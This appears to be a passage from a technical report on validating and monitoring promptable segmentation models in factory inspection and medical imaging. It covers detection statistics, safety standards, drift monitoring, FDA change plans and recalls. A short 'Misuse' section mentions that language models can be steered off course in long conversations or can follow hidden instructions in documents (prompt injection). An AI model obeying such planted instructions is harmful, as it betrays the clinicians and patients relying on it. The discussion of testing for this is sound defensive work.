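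Not every inspection needs qualification. ENIQ advises considering it when a poor inspection would have serious safety or economic consequences, or when the technique is difficult or new.

Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and offshore structures, has published a guidance note on AI in non-destructive examination. It covers similar topics, including data quality, validation, human oversight and cybersecurity. The note is advisory and does not replace any required qualification. Qualified people and organisations remain responsible for the result.

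### Why 29 cracks out of 29

Inspectors usually state performance as the probability of detection (POD) for flaws of a given size. A common target is 90% POD with 95% confidence, and the simplest way to demonstrate it is to detect 29 out of 29 flaws of that size.

Suppose the true probability of detection is only 90%. If the flaws are independent, the chance of finding all of them is:

- for 28 flaws, 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052
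- for 29 flaws, 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

With 29 flaws, a model that finds 90% or fewer has less than a 5% chance of a perfect result. Twenty-eight flaws are just too few. The same method gives larger trials that allow some misses:

| Flaws in the trial | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |

As the last column shows, a model that finds 95% of flaws exceeds the target but would fail the 29-flaw trial about three times in four, so the small trial may not save work. To demonstrate 99% detection, the model would have to find 299 flaws without a miss.

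The 29 flaws have to be separate, so 29 photographs of one crack, or 29 neighbouring slices of one scan, count as only one. The flaws also have to be close to the smallest size that matters, because a model that finds 29 large cracks may miss all the small ones.

A more informative trial uses flaws of many sizes and fits a curve:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ × ln a)))

Here a is the length of the flaw, and the trial data determine b₀ and b₁. If the fitted curve gives 50% detection at 2 millimetres and 90% at 4 millimetres, it predicts about 10% at 1 millimetre and 99% at 8 millimetres. The factory should also calculate a confidence bound, because the curve is only an estimate.

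According to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), the US military handbook on the subject sets a minimum of 60 flaws for a trial that records only whether the inspection found each flaw, and 40 for one that also uses signal strength. Real flaws are scarce, partly because engineers modify or replace a component once flaws become common. Factories can make artificial flaws, but they have to show that the model responds to them as it does to real ones.

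The trial also needs a rule for what counts as finding a crack. In Malaisree and colleagues' study, the unmodified SAM 3 covered 99% of the crack pixels on concrete surfaces, but its IoU was 0.15 because it also marked a wide area around them. If any overlap counted as a detection, a model that marked the whole image would find every crack. A sensible rule would require overlap and limit how far the mask may extend beyond the crack.

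### Why most alarms can be false

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 brackets from a production line, 10 are cracked. The model detects 90% of the cracked brackets and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cracked brackets | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 sound brackets | about 100 | about 9,890 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms are real, or about one in twelve. The inspection is still useful because it reduces the share of cracked brackets from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900 among those that pass. But someone has to recheck the 109 flagged brackets, and after eleven false alarms may well dismiss a real one. If the recheck wrongly clears one cracked bracket in ten, the line as a whole finds 81% of the cracks instead of 90%.

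A test set with equal numbers of cracked and sound parts hides this problem. With 500 of each, the same model would raise 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real. The factory therefore has to recalculate this share with the defect rate on its own line:

share of alarms that are real = (d × POD) / (d × POD + (1 − d) × f)

In this formula, d is the share of defective parts and f is the false call rate. For half the alarms on this line to be real, the false call rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

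The meaning of a published false call rate also depends on whether it is measured per image or per part. If the line photographs each bracket from ten angles and each image has an independent 1% chance of a false call, almost 10% of sound brackets will trigger an alarm.

Sound parts are cheap, so the factory can test a large number of them. The bracket line could run a blind trial with 61 cracked brackets hidden among 3,000 sound ones, with all the cracks between 4 and 5 millimetres long. The model would pass if it missed no more than two cracks and raised no more than 20 false calls. This would show, each with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 90% of such cracks and that its false call rate is below 1%. (Later sections deal with how to track false calls over time.)

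### When a mask steers a machine

A missed crack lets a bad part through inspection, but if a robot uses a mask to decide where to move, an error in the mask can cause immediate injury. Functional safety rules then apply. They cover the parts of a control system that have to work correctly to prevent injury, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone reaches into it.

IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 apply its approach to machinery. The designer estimates how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid injury. These estimates determine how reliable the safety function must be. ISO 13849-1 grades this reliability from level a to level e. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

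Suppose a worker's hand enters the danger zone once an hour, and a model that is supposed to stop the robot misses one hand in a hundred. This would cause a dangerous failure about once every hundred hours, which is 10,000 times the limit of one per million hours. To show by testing alone that the model met the limit, with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about three million hand entries without a miss.

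This comparison is only a rough guide, because the hourly limit applies mainly to random hardware faults. When a model fails to recognise a gloved hand, it will probably fail again under the same conditions. The standards control such repeatable faults through specification, design review and testing. Reviewers can read conventional safety code line by line, but they can't tell from a neural network's weights which hands it will miss. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on AI in safety functions but sets no pass mark for a segmentation model.

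Speed is another obstacle. SAM 3 took about 0.57 seconds per image on the small graphics card that Song and colleagues used. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.9 metres in that time, before the robot begins to brake.

The practical solution is to keep the mask out of the safety function. A promptable model can tell a robot where to grip a part, while a certified laser scanner stops the arm when a person comes near and a separate safety controller limits its speed and reach. A bad mask may then cause the robot to drop a part, but people's protection does not depend on the mask. If a manufacturer gives the model a safety role, the model may need the outside assessment that the Machinery Regulation requires for some self-evolving systems. The machine must then stop when the result is missing or uncertain, because an empty mask can mean that the area is clear or that the model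 failed to detect a person's hand.

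## Monitoring and updating the model in use

A new patient's scan has no reference mask, so nobody can calculate a Dice score in daily use without the expert outlining that the model is supposed to replace. Monitoring therefore relies on substitute measures that software can compute without a reference mask and that tend to get worse when the model's masks do. During validation, when it has reference masks, a hospital should check each substitute against the true error.

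### The model's own score

The model's confidence score is the easiest substitute to collect. *UncertainSAM* (Kaiser, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2025) compared SAM 2's score with the true IoU on a large collection of everyday photographs. The correlation was 0.49, so the score explained only about a quarter of the variation in IoU.

They then trained a small extra network on SAM 2's internal signals, which raised the correlation to 0.71. The network added only about 4 milliseconds to a 437-millisecond run, but training it required reference masks for similar images. *Towards Ground-truth-free Evaluation of Any Segmentation in Medical Images* (2024) presents EvanySeg, a separate model that predicts the quality of a SAM mask from the image and the mask.

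The confidence score can also lead software to select the wrong mask. When SAM, SAM 2 or SAM 3 produces several masks, software usually keeps the one with the highest score, as *BALD-SAM* (2026) does in its experiments. If the mask of the whole lung scores higher than the mask of the tumour the user wanted, the user gets the wrong mask with a high score.

### Jittered prompts

Software can also jitter the user's prompts and measure how much the mask changes, as is done to calculate the stability margin. This adds little computing time because the image encoder runs only once. Kaiser and colleagues measured 0.50 seconds for eight prompts and 0.44 seconds for one.

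On the same photographs, the variation between masks from different prompts correlated with IoU at −0.42, slightly more weakly than SAM 2's own score did. The correlation may be weaker still in practice, because Kaiser and colleagues used the reference mask both to generate the prompts and to choose among SAM 2's three candidate masks.

Jitter also can't reveal a stable mistake, such as a neat outline of the wrong organ.

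### Uncertainty maps

An uncertainty map shows where the model's probabilities are close to 0.5. A common measure is entropy, calculated for each pixel from the probability p that it belongs to the target:

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 when p is 0.99. Averaging it over the mask gives one value per case.

*IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tests several such figures on a specialist model that outlines 126 structures, counting a Dice score below 0.7 as a failure. For the 3D network, the table shows how well each figure separates failures from good masks, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

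| Warning signal | CT | MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy inside the mask | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Average entropy along the edge | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Volume of the mask (smaller is more suspicious) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement among five trained copies | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Entropy did worse than measuring the mask's volume. It was least useful along the edge, probably because good masks have uncertain edges too. Training the network five times on different selections of the data and comparing the results gave the best signal.

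Checking the 20% of structures with the most uncertain masks would have caught 81% of the 3D network's failures. About 3% of the unchecked masks would still have been failures. The network also missed 88 structures completely, and none of these signals could flag them because there was no mask to measure.

Few hospitals could train a promptable model five times, but SAM 2 comes in four sizes. In Kaiser and colleagues' study, greater disagreement among the four sizes tended to accompany lower IoU (correlation −0.54). The four sizes probably share many mistakes because they were trained on similar data.

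*Segment Any Tumour* (Peiris, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a promptable 3D model with a built-in confidence map. A second network examines each mask and marks uncertain regions. A hospital would need to compare such a map with its own reference masks before using it to decide which cases to review.

### A second model

A second model can outline the same target, and software can flag cases where the two masks differ. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (Gupta and Singla, 2026) tested this on 1,223 colonoscopy images. The first model needed no prompts. A Dice score below 0.5 counted as a failure. The table shows the AUC for each check, with and without the images in which a model returned an empty mask.

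| Check | All images | Without empty masks |
|---|---|---|
| Second model with a different design | 0.960 | 0.876 |
| Second copy of the same design, trained separately | 0.923 | 0.783 |
| MedSAM, prompted with a box around the first mask | 0.863 | Not given |
| Roundness of the mask | 0.927 | 0.709 |
| First model run on altered copies of the image | 0.905 | 0.621 |

The left-hand column makes every method look better than it is, because an empty mask is easy to notice.

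MedSAM's result is the most relevant to promptable models. At its best cut-off, MedSAM flagged 177 of the 236 failures. These appear to be the 177 images for which the first model had produced an empty mask, which a pixel count would also have found. The AUC implies that MedSAM ranked the other 59 failures about as well as chance. The box prompt determined where MedSAM segmented, so it repeated the first model's mistake.

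A useful second opinion therefore needs its own prompt, placed by another person, or a specialist model that needs no prompt.

The method also needs a different rule for two empty masks on a production line, where they usually mean that the part is sound. In this test they always meant a failure, and Gupta and Singla scored them as complete disagreement.

### Reverse classification accuracy

*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) introduced a less obvious check, which uses old scans that already have reference masks:

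1. Treat the new mask as if it were correct.
2. Give the new scan and its mask to a second model as its only example.
3. Have the second model outline the same structure on the old scans.
4. Score those outlines against the old reference masks, and take the best score as an estimate of the new mask's Dice score.

A second model trained on a good mask should outline at least some of the old scans well, while one trained on a bad mask should outline all of them poorly.

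The classic version takes about a minute per image. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 0.7 seconds by using SAM 2 as the second model. SAM 2 treats the new image and an old one as two frames of a video and carries the mask from one to the other. For each new image, the software picks the eight most similar old ones. On microscope images of cell nuclei, its estimates correlated with the true Dice scores at about 0.76, while the classic method failed completely.

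This check can catch errors that jitter misses. If the model has outlined the bladder instead of the uterus, the second model will probably outline bladders on the old scans too, and those outlines will score close to zero against the uterus masks. The check should work less well for tumours, because their shape and position often differ between patients.

Cosarinsky and colleagues also turn the estimate into a range that should contain the true Dice score 90% of the time. With SAM 2, the ranges contained the true score 82% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset. The 90% guarantee holds only if new images resemble those used to set the ranges, so it is least reliable just after a hospital changes its scanner. The bad masks in these tests came from partly trained networks, so the method still needs testing on masks from real clinical use.

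### Simple rules and unusual images

Some checks need only a few lines of code. Software can flag a mask that is empty, falls into several pieces, touches the edge of the scan or has twice the volume of the patient's previous one. These rules miss any mask that is wrong but plausible. They also flag correct masks of tumours that have doubled in size, so a flag should lead to a review rather than block the result.

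An input-shift detector compares new images with those used in validation. It can use the scanner model, slice thickness and brightness, or the image encoder's embeddings. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) surveys this field. Such a detector can raise an alarm on a new scanner's first day, before anyone has noticed a bad mask.

However, a model may segment an unusual image well or an ordinary one badly. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) found that SAM's worst failures on unaltered abdominal CT scans were on slices with little or no spleen. Every abdominal scan contains such slices, so an input-shift detector would be unlikely to flag them.

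Prompts are also an input to a promptable model, so a department can track the typical box size, the number of clicks and the phrases people type. If the boxes suddenly get larger, new staff may have learned to draw them differently.

### What users' corrections reveal

When users correct the masks, the software can compare each raw mask with the final one. Useful measures include the change in volume, the largest distance the edge moved, and the length of outline the user redrew. This length, called added path length, correlates well with editing time, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Contour ProtégéAI+* (2026).

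The department also needs to define a heavy edit, for example as any correction that changes the volume by more than 10%. The definition should include cases where the user rejects the mask and draws the outline by hand, because otherwise the figures will omit the worst failures. Repeated prompting is another warning sign, even if the final mask needs no manual correction.

An unedited mask may still be wrong. The user may have been in a hurry or accepted the draft because of automation bias. Suppose that 12% of masks need heavy correction and users catch five out of six, so the heavy edit rate is 10%. A year later, 20% need heavy correction but users catch only half. The heavy edit rate is still 10%, but the share of all masks that need heavy correction and don't get it has risen from 2% to 10%.

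A falling edit rate is therefore ambiguous too, because the model may have improved or people may have stopped checking its output. Planting a few known errors, as in the test for automation bias, helps distinguish the two.

### Why false calls can give an earlier warning

Workers on an inspection line usually recheck each alarm, so they discover false alarms within minutes, but they may not discover a missed crack until the part fails.

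False calls are also much more common than misses. In the earlier batch of 10,000 brackets, the model raised about 100 false calls and missed one of the ten cracked brackets. If a change in lighting doubled both errors, a batch of the same size would have about 200 false calls and two misses. The extra 100 false calls would be obvious, but the extra miss could easily be chance.

This warning works only if the change increases both kinds of error. Dimmer lighting could hide both scratches and cracks, so false calls would fall while misses rose. The factory should therefore investigate any sharp rise or fall in false calls. It can also check for misses directly by sending a few parts with known cracks down the line on every shift.

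### A control chart for heavy edits

A control chart shows whether a week's result is outside the range that chance would normally produce. Suppose a department processes 200 cases a week and users normally make heavy edits to 10% of the masks. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the normal rate:

upper limit = p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 0.10 + 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 0.164

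Here p is the normal rate and n is the number of cases. The limit is about 16.4%, so 33 or more heavy edits in a week raise an alarm. If nothing has changed, this will happen about once in seven years.

Such a strict limit is slow to detect real changes. If the true rate rises to 15%, the department should expect 30 heavy edits a week, but the number will reach 33 in only about three weeks out of ten. The chance that four weeks will pass without an alarm is almost one in four, and by then users will have made about 40 more heavy edits than normal.

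The problem is bigger for small departments because, with 20 cases a week, the limit is about 30%. If the true rate were 15%, the observed weekly rate would exceed that limit in only about one week in 45.

A cumulative chart detects lasting changes sooner by adding up small excesses. Each week, the department adds the number of heavy edits to a running total and subtracts 25, which is halfway between the normal 20 and the 30 it wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, the department resets it to zero. The chart signals a change when the total passes 10.

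| Week | Heavy edits | Share of cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 14.0% | 3 |
| 3 | 31 | 15.5% | 9 |
| 4 | 27 | 13.5% | 11 (alarm) |

The simple chart would not have raised an alarm in any of these weeks. The cumulative chart helps most with small changes. If the true rate rises to 12.5%, the cumulative chart takes about 12 weeks on average to raise an alarm, compared with 17 for the simple chart, and it doesn't cause more false alarms.

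Separate charts for each scanner, user group or type of target make the cause of a change easier to find, but ten simple charts would together raise a false alarm about every eight months. Separating the targets is especially important for a promptable model. If radiologists start using the liver product on smaller tumours, the edit rate may rise even though the model works as well as before.

### Random expert audits

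Charts of edits can't detect errors that users overlook. To find those errors, the department has to have an expert outline a random sample of targets without seeing the accepted masks, then score the masks against the expert's outlines.

The department should sample unedited masks separately. If an audit of 60 finds no serious errors, the department can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of unedited masks have one. Outlining all 60 by hand would take about nine hours, based on the roughly nine minutes per outline that Ma and colleagues recorded for CT lesions. Auditing five masks a week would complete the sample in 12 weeks.

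An audit is too slow to catch a sudden failure, but it measures the actual error. It also shows whether the faster signals still work. If masks with low confidence scores are no worse than the others, the department should stop using the score to choose cases for review.

Experts should also review the cases that the automatic checks flag, but the department should keep those results separate from the random sample, because including them would make the model look worse than it is.

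### What to log

Suppose an oncologist asks why a patient's tumour volume rose by 40% between two scans. To find out whether the tumour grew, the hospital needs a record of both measurements:

- the exact image that the model received, or a reliable link to it
- every prompt, including its coordinates or wording, in the order the user gave them
- the version of the model and of the surrounding software
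- the settings, such as the contrast window and the probability cut-off
- the raw mask, its confidence score and any other masks the model offered
- the edited mask, who approved it and when
- the volume or other result calculated from the mask

The hospital can use this record to check each possible cause. If the box was around a different lesion, the prompt was wrong. If the raw masks are similar but the edited ones differ, the increase came from a correction. If both masks look right, the tumour may really have grown, or the volume calculation may be wrong.

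The hospital should save the raw mask even if it can rerun the model, because a software update or a different graphics card may change the result slightly. It should also log empty results and abandoned attempts, because a record of approved masks would leave out failures such as a radiologist typing three phrases, getting nothing and giving up.

### Replacing one version with another

Monitoring results are easier to interpret when the model version is frozen, because any change in them must come from the images, the users or the surrounding software. When the company or hospital eventually wants a newer model, it needs to run a regression test before switching, to check that the new version has not become worse at anything the old one did well.

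The tester can run both versions on the logged images and initial prompts, then have people make new corrections. The tester has to compare the versions separately on each target, because averages over all organs could hide a failure like SAM 3's on the bladder.

The tester should also set a limit on losses in individual cases. For example, the new version might pass only if no more than 2% of masks lose over 10 Dice points.

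A new version's measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, even if its masks are just as accurate. Suppose it draws the edge of a tumour 30 millimetres across one millimetre further out than the old version did, and experts would accept either outline. The measured volume rises by 21%, so a tumour scanned before and after the switch would seem to have grown even if its size had not changed. The hospital can avoid this by remeasuring the earlier scan with the new version.

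It also makes sense to keep the old version installed for a while, so that the department can return to it within minutes.

### The FDA's change control plans

A company normally needs a new clearance if it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get a set of changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives guidance on these plans for AI devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August 2025 version, which also covers labelling and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

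MIM Software's Contour ProtégéAI+ has such a plan, which the FDA reviewed and cleared together with the 2026 version. The plan allows five kinds of change:

- new models for CT or MR scans
- new models for cone-beam CT scans (taken on the treatment machine) from certain Elekta systems
- retraining with better data
- retraining on a network design that the FDA has already cleared
- applying existing CT models to the Elekta scans after testing them again

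A retrained MIM model must still pass at least two of three tests for each organ, but the boundary distance and Dice tests now compare it with a fixed limit and the latest release instead of the atlas. MIM must also check results by age, sex, scanner and institution, and compare how much of the outline needs redrawing.

Comparing each version only with the last would allow small losses to add up over several releases. The plan reduces this risk by basing the fixed Dice limit on results MIM has already published. But an organ can still fail the Dice test and stay in the product if it passes the other two tests.

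When an update is ready, MIM contacts its customers and sends release notes that list the known problems, so that each hospital can decide whether to install it. A hospital with its own monitoring can run the new version on its logged cases before deciding.

Such a plan would be harder to write for a promptable model, because no company could write a meaningful test for "any structure the user points at". MIM lists the specific organs it may add, and its product is not intended for outlining lesions. A company could plan to replace SAM 3 with a later version for a specific use, such as outlining liver metastases, and specify a test that uses boxes drawn by radiologists.

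These plans are still uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June, of which 12 referred to a plan. DeepBT Detector-Plus and AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, which both draw outlines for radiotherapy, did not have one, and neither did version 7.6 of Synapse PACS, the successor to the Fujifilm version with the line-prompted lesion tool. Companies can also use a Special 510(k), a shorter review for some changes to their own devices. That quarter, these reviews took a median of 29 days, compared with 170.5 for traditional ones.

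### What recalls and incident reports show

The clearest public case involves RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RayStation* (2023), the error appeared when users outlined a structure with the program's deep learning tool and then expanded, shrank or combined the result. The new shape was wrong, so the dose figures calculated from it could lead a clinic to approve an unsuitable plan.

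The error came from a later step in the software, not from the neural network, so a test that scored only the network's masks would have missed it. A regression test therefore has to cover every step up to the final volume, safety margin or dose.

RaySearch, the manufacturer, emailed its customers in January 2021, explained how to avoid the problem and asked them to confirm that they had read the notice. The FDA did not post its record, which covers five systems in the United States, until June 2023. A hospital that relied on the public database would have learned of the problem more than two years after the email.

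Later recalls of the same program also involve errors that occur after someone has drawn an outline. In a November 2025 case, the software did not always mark a calculated dose as out of date after a user changed certain outlines (FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall RayStation* (2026)). beudamed's *psur report*, a weaker source because it is a compilation of recall records, lists an August 2025 error in expanding or shrinking outlines for patients scanned in certain positions.

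There appears to be no public recall of a promptable segmentation model, and no published account of monitoring one over months of routine use. This is weak evidence that the models are safe, because few cleared products use them and informal use may leave no record. A radiologist who corrects a bad mask has no reason to report it as an incident, and factories rarely publish their inspection errors.

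There also seems to be no monitoring guidance specific to promptable models. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on automatic outlines is the nearest starting point for a radiotherapy department, but the department would have to add its own rules for logging and checking prompts.

A hospital that runs downloaded model weights may have no manufacturer to notify it of faults. The person named in its register should therefore follow the developer's release notes and bug reports, and stop using the model if a reported problem affects patients.

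## How the demands differ from those for language models

Radiologists are starting to use language models too. Harrison.ai's software drafts a written report from a patient's current scan, earlier scans and history, and a radiologist edits and approves the draft. A hospital could use a promptable model to outline a liver metastasis on a CT scan and a language model to describe it as a "3 cm lesion in the right lobe, larger than in March". Both models can be wrong about the tumour, but the hospital has to check for their errors in different ways.

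### The regulatory position of report drafting

The FDA has given Harrison.ai's drafting software a Breakthrough Device Designation but has not cleared it. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the software as investigational. The designation gives a company more contact with FDA reviewers, but the device still needs clearance or approval, which only 16% of designated devices have obtained. Aidoc has the same designation for a tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

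In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none with generative AI, which creates content such as text or images. In UpDoc, a diabetes app that may seem like an exception, the language model only handles the conversation with patients, while a locked algorithm works out the insulin dose, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*.

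The FDA may not count UpDoc as a generative AI-enabled device because of how it defines that category. The agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), written for an advisory committee, covers devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality".

Language models do not face a separate legal standard so far, and the differences are mostly practical. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the FDA doesn't seem to intend one. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

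### What counts as correct

Software can compare a predicted mask with a reference mask by counting the voxels that differ. Text is harder to compare because the number of differing words doesn't measure the difference in meaning. "A 3 cm lesion" means the same as "a mass measuring 30 mm", while adding "no" to "new lesion" reverses its meaning.

Testers often grade text with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical language models, two groups of physicians each used rubrics to make 82,500 decisions about the same 2,750 answers. The groups agreed substantially overall, but their agreement varied between answers.

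People also have to grade each new version of a language model, because it writes new sentences that someone must read. For a segmentation model, software can score each new version in minutes once experts have drawn the reference masks. If a language model is tested on 200 scans with five drafts each, and grading takes three minutes per draft, every version needs 50 hours of a clinician's time.

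Developers often use a second language model as the grader instead. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 such graders, in which simple percentage agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each pass 90% of reports, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A company that published only the 90% agreement would make its grader look much better than it is.

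Pass marks are easier to justify for masks than for open-ended answers. For the imaginary liver product, the limit on volume error follows from how much growth would change treatment. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) criticises the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper for not explaining how companies should set the requirements behind a pass mark when a device's output varies. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper does suggest comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice".

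### Repeatability and the range of prompts

In its 2024 paper, the FDA lists image segmentation among the tasks of non-generative models, which it says are "generally considered reproducible". A factory that twice gives a frozen SAM 3 the same photograph of a bracket and the word "crack" should get practically the same mask both times.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two draft reports on the same chest X-ray can differ. If one draft in ten omits a small nodule, a tester who generates only one draft will probably not see the omission. Testers therefore need to run a language model several times on each case.

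The advantage of segmentation models is limited because people rarely place exactly the same prompt twice, and the study of medical students showed that differences in prompts can change a mask substantially.

Clicks and boxes are easy to enumerate. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels allows 262,144 different single clicks. At 50 milliseconds each, a computer could try them all in under four hours and map which ones produce an acceptable mask. There are about 17 billion possible boxes, too many to try, but a tester can sample them and measure the distance between any two.

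Differences in wording can't be measured on such a scale. "Is there a fracture?" and "Where is the fracture?" look similar, but the second implies that there is one. The FDA warns that slightly different phrasing can change a generative model's response, and considers it unreasonable to expect every conceivable input to be tested.

### Noticing errors before and during use

A radiologist who lays a mask over the scan can see at once that it has leaked into the spleen. To catch a false sentence from a language model, they have to check the image for what the sentence describes. The 2024 FDA paper gives the example of software that summarises a consultation and adds a diagnosis nobody raised, an error known as a hallucination. A checklist of expected content may not penalise hallucinations, which *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) identifies as a blind spot of medical evaluation.

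Omissions are hard to see in both segmentations and generated text, because a missed tumour is neither outlined nor mentioned. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites a general test of long answers in which omissions made up about two-thirds of failures in the weakest models and over a quarter in the strongest. The test was not medical, so the shares may differ for radiology reports.

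In Harrison.ai's internal validation, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without AI had missed, so 37% were missing from both. The company's announcement does not give the share of abnormalities that a radiologist would find but the draft leaves out. Automation bias could lead radiologists to miss those findings, especially if they work faster with a draft, and in a pilot study they took 49% less time.

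Corrections are a better warning signal for masks than for text. If a radiologist moves the edge of a mask by 6 millimetres, the software can record the distance and the change in volume. In a report, deleting the word "no" can reverse a finding, while rewriting a paragraph in the hospital's usual style can change fifty words without changing any findings. A control chart of edited words would therefore be misleading, so the hospital would have to sort the edits by clinical meaning.

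The FDA is considering three ways to monitor generative devices, according to Innolitics. Companies could repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for drift in performance. These methods would suit segmentation too, and the clinician review closely resembles the random expert audits described earlier.

### Misuse

A user can lead a language model away from its intended use over a long conversation, and a document can contain hidden instructions that the model follows (prompt injection). The FDA's proposed tests cover both problems and count excessive refusal as a failure. Innolitics reports that the tests also cover emotional manipulation, because a language model may respond differently to the same medical question when the user frames it as a desperate plea. This problem has no known counterpart in a segmentation model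 whose only prompt is a box.

Models that accept only clicks and boxes are easier to misuse without detection, because they return a mask for every prompt, whatever its purpose. An inspector under pressure could keep prompting until a part passes. Suppose a crack is 52 millimetres long, the limit is 50, and the measured length varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres. One attempt has about a 25% chance of giving a length below the limit, and four independent attempts have about a 69% chance of giving at least one. A log of every prompt would reveal the repeated attempts, which a record of only the final mask would omit.

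### Where segmentation is the harder case

Language models rarely have to be as precise about position as segmentation models. A radiologist's report can describe a 28 mm tumour as "about 3 cm" without misleading anyone, but a mask that makes the same tumour 30 mm across overstates its volume by 23%. In radiotherapy, a similar error at the edge of the mask can determine whether tissue receives the full dose.

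A segmentation model also gives no reasons for its mask. If a drafted report calls a lesion suspicious, the radiologist can ask why, and the language model might give an irregular edge as the reason. That may not be what produced the answer, but the radiologist can check whether the edge is irregular. If a mask stops 5 millimetres short of a tumour's edge, the radiologist has no stated reason to check. The confidence score applies to the whole mask and does not explain why the mask ends where it does.

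People also normally read a language model's report before acting on it, whereas a mask may be used to calculate a volume or a dose, or to reject a part, without anyone looking at it. An oncologist who sees "+24%" in a table of tumour volumes has no reason to open the scan, and may never see that the increase came from the mask leaking beyond the tumour.

### Are reference masks just opinions?

Scoring a segmentation model is partly subjective, because experts draw most reference masks and often disagree. A Dice score therefore partly measures agreement with the judgement of whoever drew the mask. Some statements in a medical report written by a language model can be checked more reliably than any tumour outline, because a biopsy can show whether a lesion was cancer.

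Experts' masks all have the same format, so software can calculate how far apart they are in millimetres and reuse them for the next version of the model. With text, someone first has to decide whether two sentences disagree.

Whether a mask can be checked against a physical measurement depends on the target. A factory can measure the real crack, but a clinical target volume has no visible edge, so two quite different masks of it can both be defensible. Judging such a mask is closer to grading a written report, and a panel of clinicians may be a better basis for comparison than a single reference outline.

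### When a language model controls the segmentation model

The demands also differ less when a segmentation model accepts phrases, because its results can then depend on wording. SAM 3, for example, gave different results for "nuclei" and "cell". The difference shrinks further in *SegBanana* (2026), where an image-generating model produces the mask as a coloured picture. The FDA's definition of generative AI, as quoted by RAPS, includes models that create images, so such a system might fall under any future guidance even though its output is a mask.

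Several recent systems have a language model operate a separate segmentation model. In *MedSAM-Agent* (2026), the language model receives the image with the current mask overlaid in transparent green. At each step, it can add a box, add a point or stop. *IBISAgent* (2026) alternates written reasoning with click commands. This gives users some reasoning they can question, although it explains the clicks rather than the edge of the mask.

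*MedSAM3* describes an agent that can handle longer requests than the three-word phrases its segmentation model was trained on. A language model analyzes the image and the request, makes a plan and calls the segmentation model. It then checks the mask and either revises the prompt, accepts the result or determines that no valid mask exists. In the experiment, Gemini 3 Pro did this for three rounds on breast ultrasound images.

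| System | Dice, breast ultrasound |
|---|---|
| MedSAM3, phrase only | 0.27 |
| U-Net, a specialist model | 0.76 |
| MedSAM3, phrase and reference box | 0.78 |
| MedSAM3 agent | 0.81 |

The gain over the version with a reference box is 0.03, measured on one dataset and reported without a confidence interval. The paper does not specify whether the agent also received a reference box. If it did, the result shows that the agent can refine a mask but not that it can find a tumour. The paper also notes that the agent helps less when the segmentation model misunderstands the target.

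### Testing the combined system

Good results for each part of a system don't guarantee a good result for the whole system. *RadContour* (2026) tested MedSAM2 on the first 20 cases of each of its benchmarks. The Dice score was 0.82 with boxes from the reference masks and 0.49 with boxes from a language model. When the language model also traced the outlines, 20% of the lost Dice came from imperfect outlines inside a correct box. The other 80% came from errors in locating the target, including 22% from masks on slices that didn't contain it.

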